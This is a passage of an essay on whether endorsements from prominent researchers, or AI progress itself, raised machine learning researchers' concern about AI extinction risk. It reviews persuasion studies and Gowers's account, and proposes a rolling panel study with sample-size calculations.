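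In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026), 97 Americans read excerpts from three articles about the dangers of AI and were afterwards more negative about AI's effect on society. The data fit a change in their views about 147,000 times better than no change (the Bayes factor), which is extremely strong evidence.

The readers also lost confidence in safety testing, but Hou and colleagues asked different questions about testing before and after the reading, which could explain some of that shift. The result was inconclusive on whether humans might lose control of AI, the subject closest to Hinton's warning. An alarming text can evidently worsen people's opinion of AI without making them clearly more worried about losing control of it.

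Raising concern is also different from moving people to act. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports a test of messages on 1,063 people. Messages about existential risk performed worst in every demographic group, while those about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people.

Experiments on climate change come closer to testing the effect of endorsements. Psychologists have told people that about 97% of climate scientists think humans are warming the planet, and then measured those people's opinions. This usually raises their estimates of how many scientists agree much more than it raises their own concern. An honest message about AI could not report such strong agreement, because leading researchers disagree in public. Machine learning researchers are experts themselves, so they may also defer less to a famous colleague than the public does to scientists.

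### How one mathematician came to look into it

Timothy Gowers, a mathematician who won the Fields Medal, described in October 2026 how he had started to take the risk seriously. He had always worried more about climate change, but knew that "a lot of very intelligent people" disagreed with him and that he had thought much less about AI. He also admits in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (Gowers, 2026) that he had avoided the subject because he feared it would force moral responsibilities on him.

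Jacob Tsimerman, another Fields medallist, had announced in the summer that he was giving up mathematical research to work on AI safety. He then founded an institute for it and asked Gowers to join its scientific advisory panel. Gowers agreed because he didn't know how worried to be and decided it was time to think harder about it. At a conference dinner, the mathematician Jessica Wang gave him a copy of Soares and Yudkowsky's book, which he finished within 24 hours.

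In this case, other people's concern mainly got Gowers to pay attention. It didn't settle the question for him, and he says he is far too uncertain to persuade anyone of a particular view. A survey soon after Tsimerman's announcement might have found no change in Gowers's estimate of the risk, although he was about to spend weeks reading about it.

Without that push, arguments had affected Gowers much less. In January 2025, he recorded a three-hour conversation with Yudkowsky, and says he offered little more than the objections that first come to mind. By October 2026, both the people around him and AI had changed. Tsimerman himself left mathematics partly because he saw little future for the kind of research he enjoyed. Even in a single, carefully told story, it is hard to separate the influence of colleagues from that of the technology.

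### Other things that changed in 2023

Several other events of the period could have raised or lowered concern:

- **Media coverage.** ChatGPT reached 100 million monthly users in two months, according to Mannie (2023), and AI was soon in the news every day. Coverage spread the warnings, but also the replies. *Big bang, low bar*, an essay on how the public debates risk, discusses a *Nature* editorial that told people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday". A researcher who trusts *Nature* could have become less worried.
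- **Regulation.** The White House, Downing Street and the European Parliament all took up the question of existential risk. This may have made it seem more respectable, or made researchers fear restrictions on their work and so play the danger down. Britain's AI Safety Summit took place in November 2023, after the AI Impacts survey, so only the publicity beforehand could have affected the answers.
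- **Safety funding and jobs.** New grants and posts give researchers a reason to read about catastrophic risk and to describe their own work in those terms.
- **Growth of the field.** Newcomers can shift the average, though probably not by much before October 2023.

A comparison group would help test some of these explanations. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) draws on surveys of local officials in 2022 and 2023. Officials saw the same headlines as researchers but had less professional reason to care what Hinton thought. If matching questions showed that both groups had changed equally, general publicity would be a more likely explanation than anything specific to machine learning. But officials could try ChatGPT too, so the comparison couldn't separate the effect of AI progress from that of endorsements.

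### A study that could separate the causes

It is too late to run the ideal study of 2023, but a study started now could explain the next change in researchers' concern. A panel of researchers, recruited from conference author lists as AI Impacts does, would confidentially answer the same questions several times a year.

The organisers should spread the interviews out, with a random part of the panel answering each week. When a senior researcher publicly warns about AI, they can then compare people who answered just before the warning with people who answered just after. With 60 answers a week and four weeks on each side, the margin of error would be about 4 points. Adjusting for each person's previous answer could reduce it to about 2.5, if answers in consecutive rounds have a correlation of 0.8. Some warnings will come in weeks without a major AI result, and some results in weeks without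 a warning, so over a few years the organisers could estimate the effects of warnings and results separately.

An experiment inside the panel would provide a cleaner test. Each researcher would read two short texts. One would be either a real warning from a senior colleague or an unrelated text by the same person. The other would describe either a little-known recent AI result or a result from another science. Random assignment would create four groups: warning only, AI result only, both and neither. Comparing the group that read both with the others would show whether the two causes reinforce each other, as they seem to have done for Bengio.

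For a comparison between two groups, the number of people needed in each is:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × SD² × (1 − r²) / d²

Here SD is the standard deviation of the answers, r is the correlation between a person's answers before and after reading, and d is the smallest effect worth finding. With an SD of 23 points, as in the 2023 survey, a correlation of 0.8 and an effect of 3 points, n is about 330. To detect a 3-point difference in the effect of a warning depending on the AI result, the study would need twice as many people in each group, or about 2,650 in total, slightly fewer than answered the AI Impacts survey in 2023.

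Another experiment could separate the effect of a famous name from that of a good argument. In 2024, Bengio and Hinton published a paper on extreme AI risks with 23 co-authors, some much less well known. Organisers could show all participants the same passage from the paper, truthfully naming Hinton as an author to one group, a lesser-known co-author to another and nobody to a third. If only the argument matters, all three groups should react the same way.

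The questions should cover each way an endorsement might affect researchers' answers. In addition to answering the questions that distinguish a change of mind from greater openness, researchers should estimate the risk both by a set date and with no time limit, and rate the main arguments. Before seeing any list of possible causes, they should also say in their own words what, if anything, has changed their mind since the last round.

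Even this study could underestimate the effect of endorsements. A paragraph in a questionnaire takes a minute to read, whereas researchers heard about Hinton's warning for months from journalists, students and relatives. Many had probably also read it before they joined the panel. The rolling interviews would capture more of this wider effect, but only for warnings that nobody expected.
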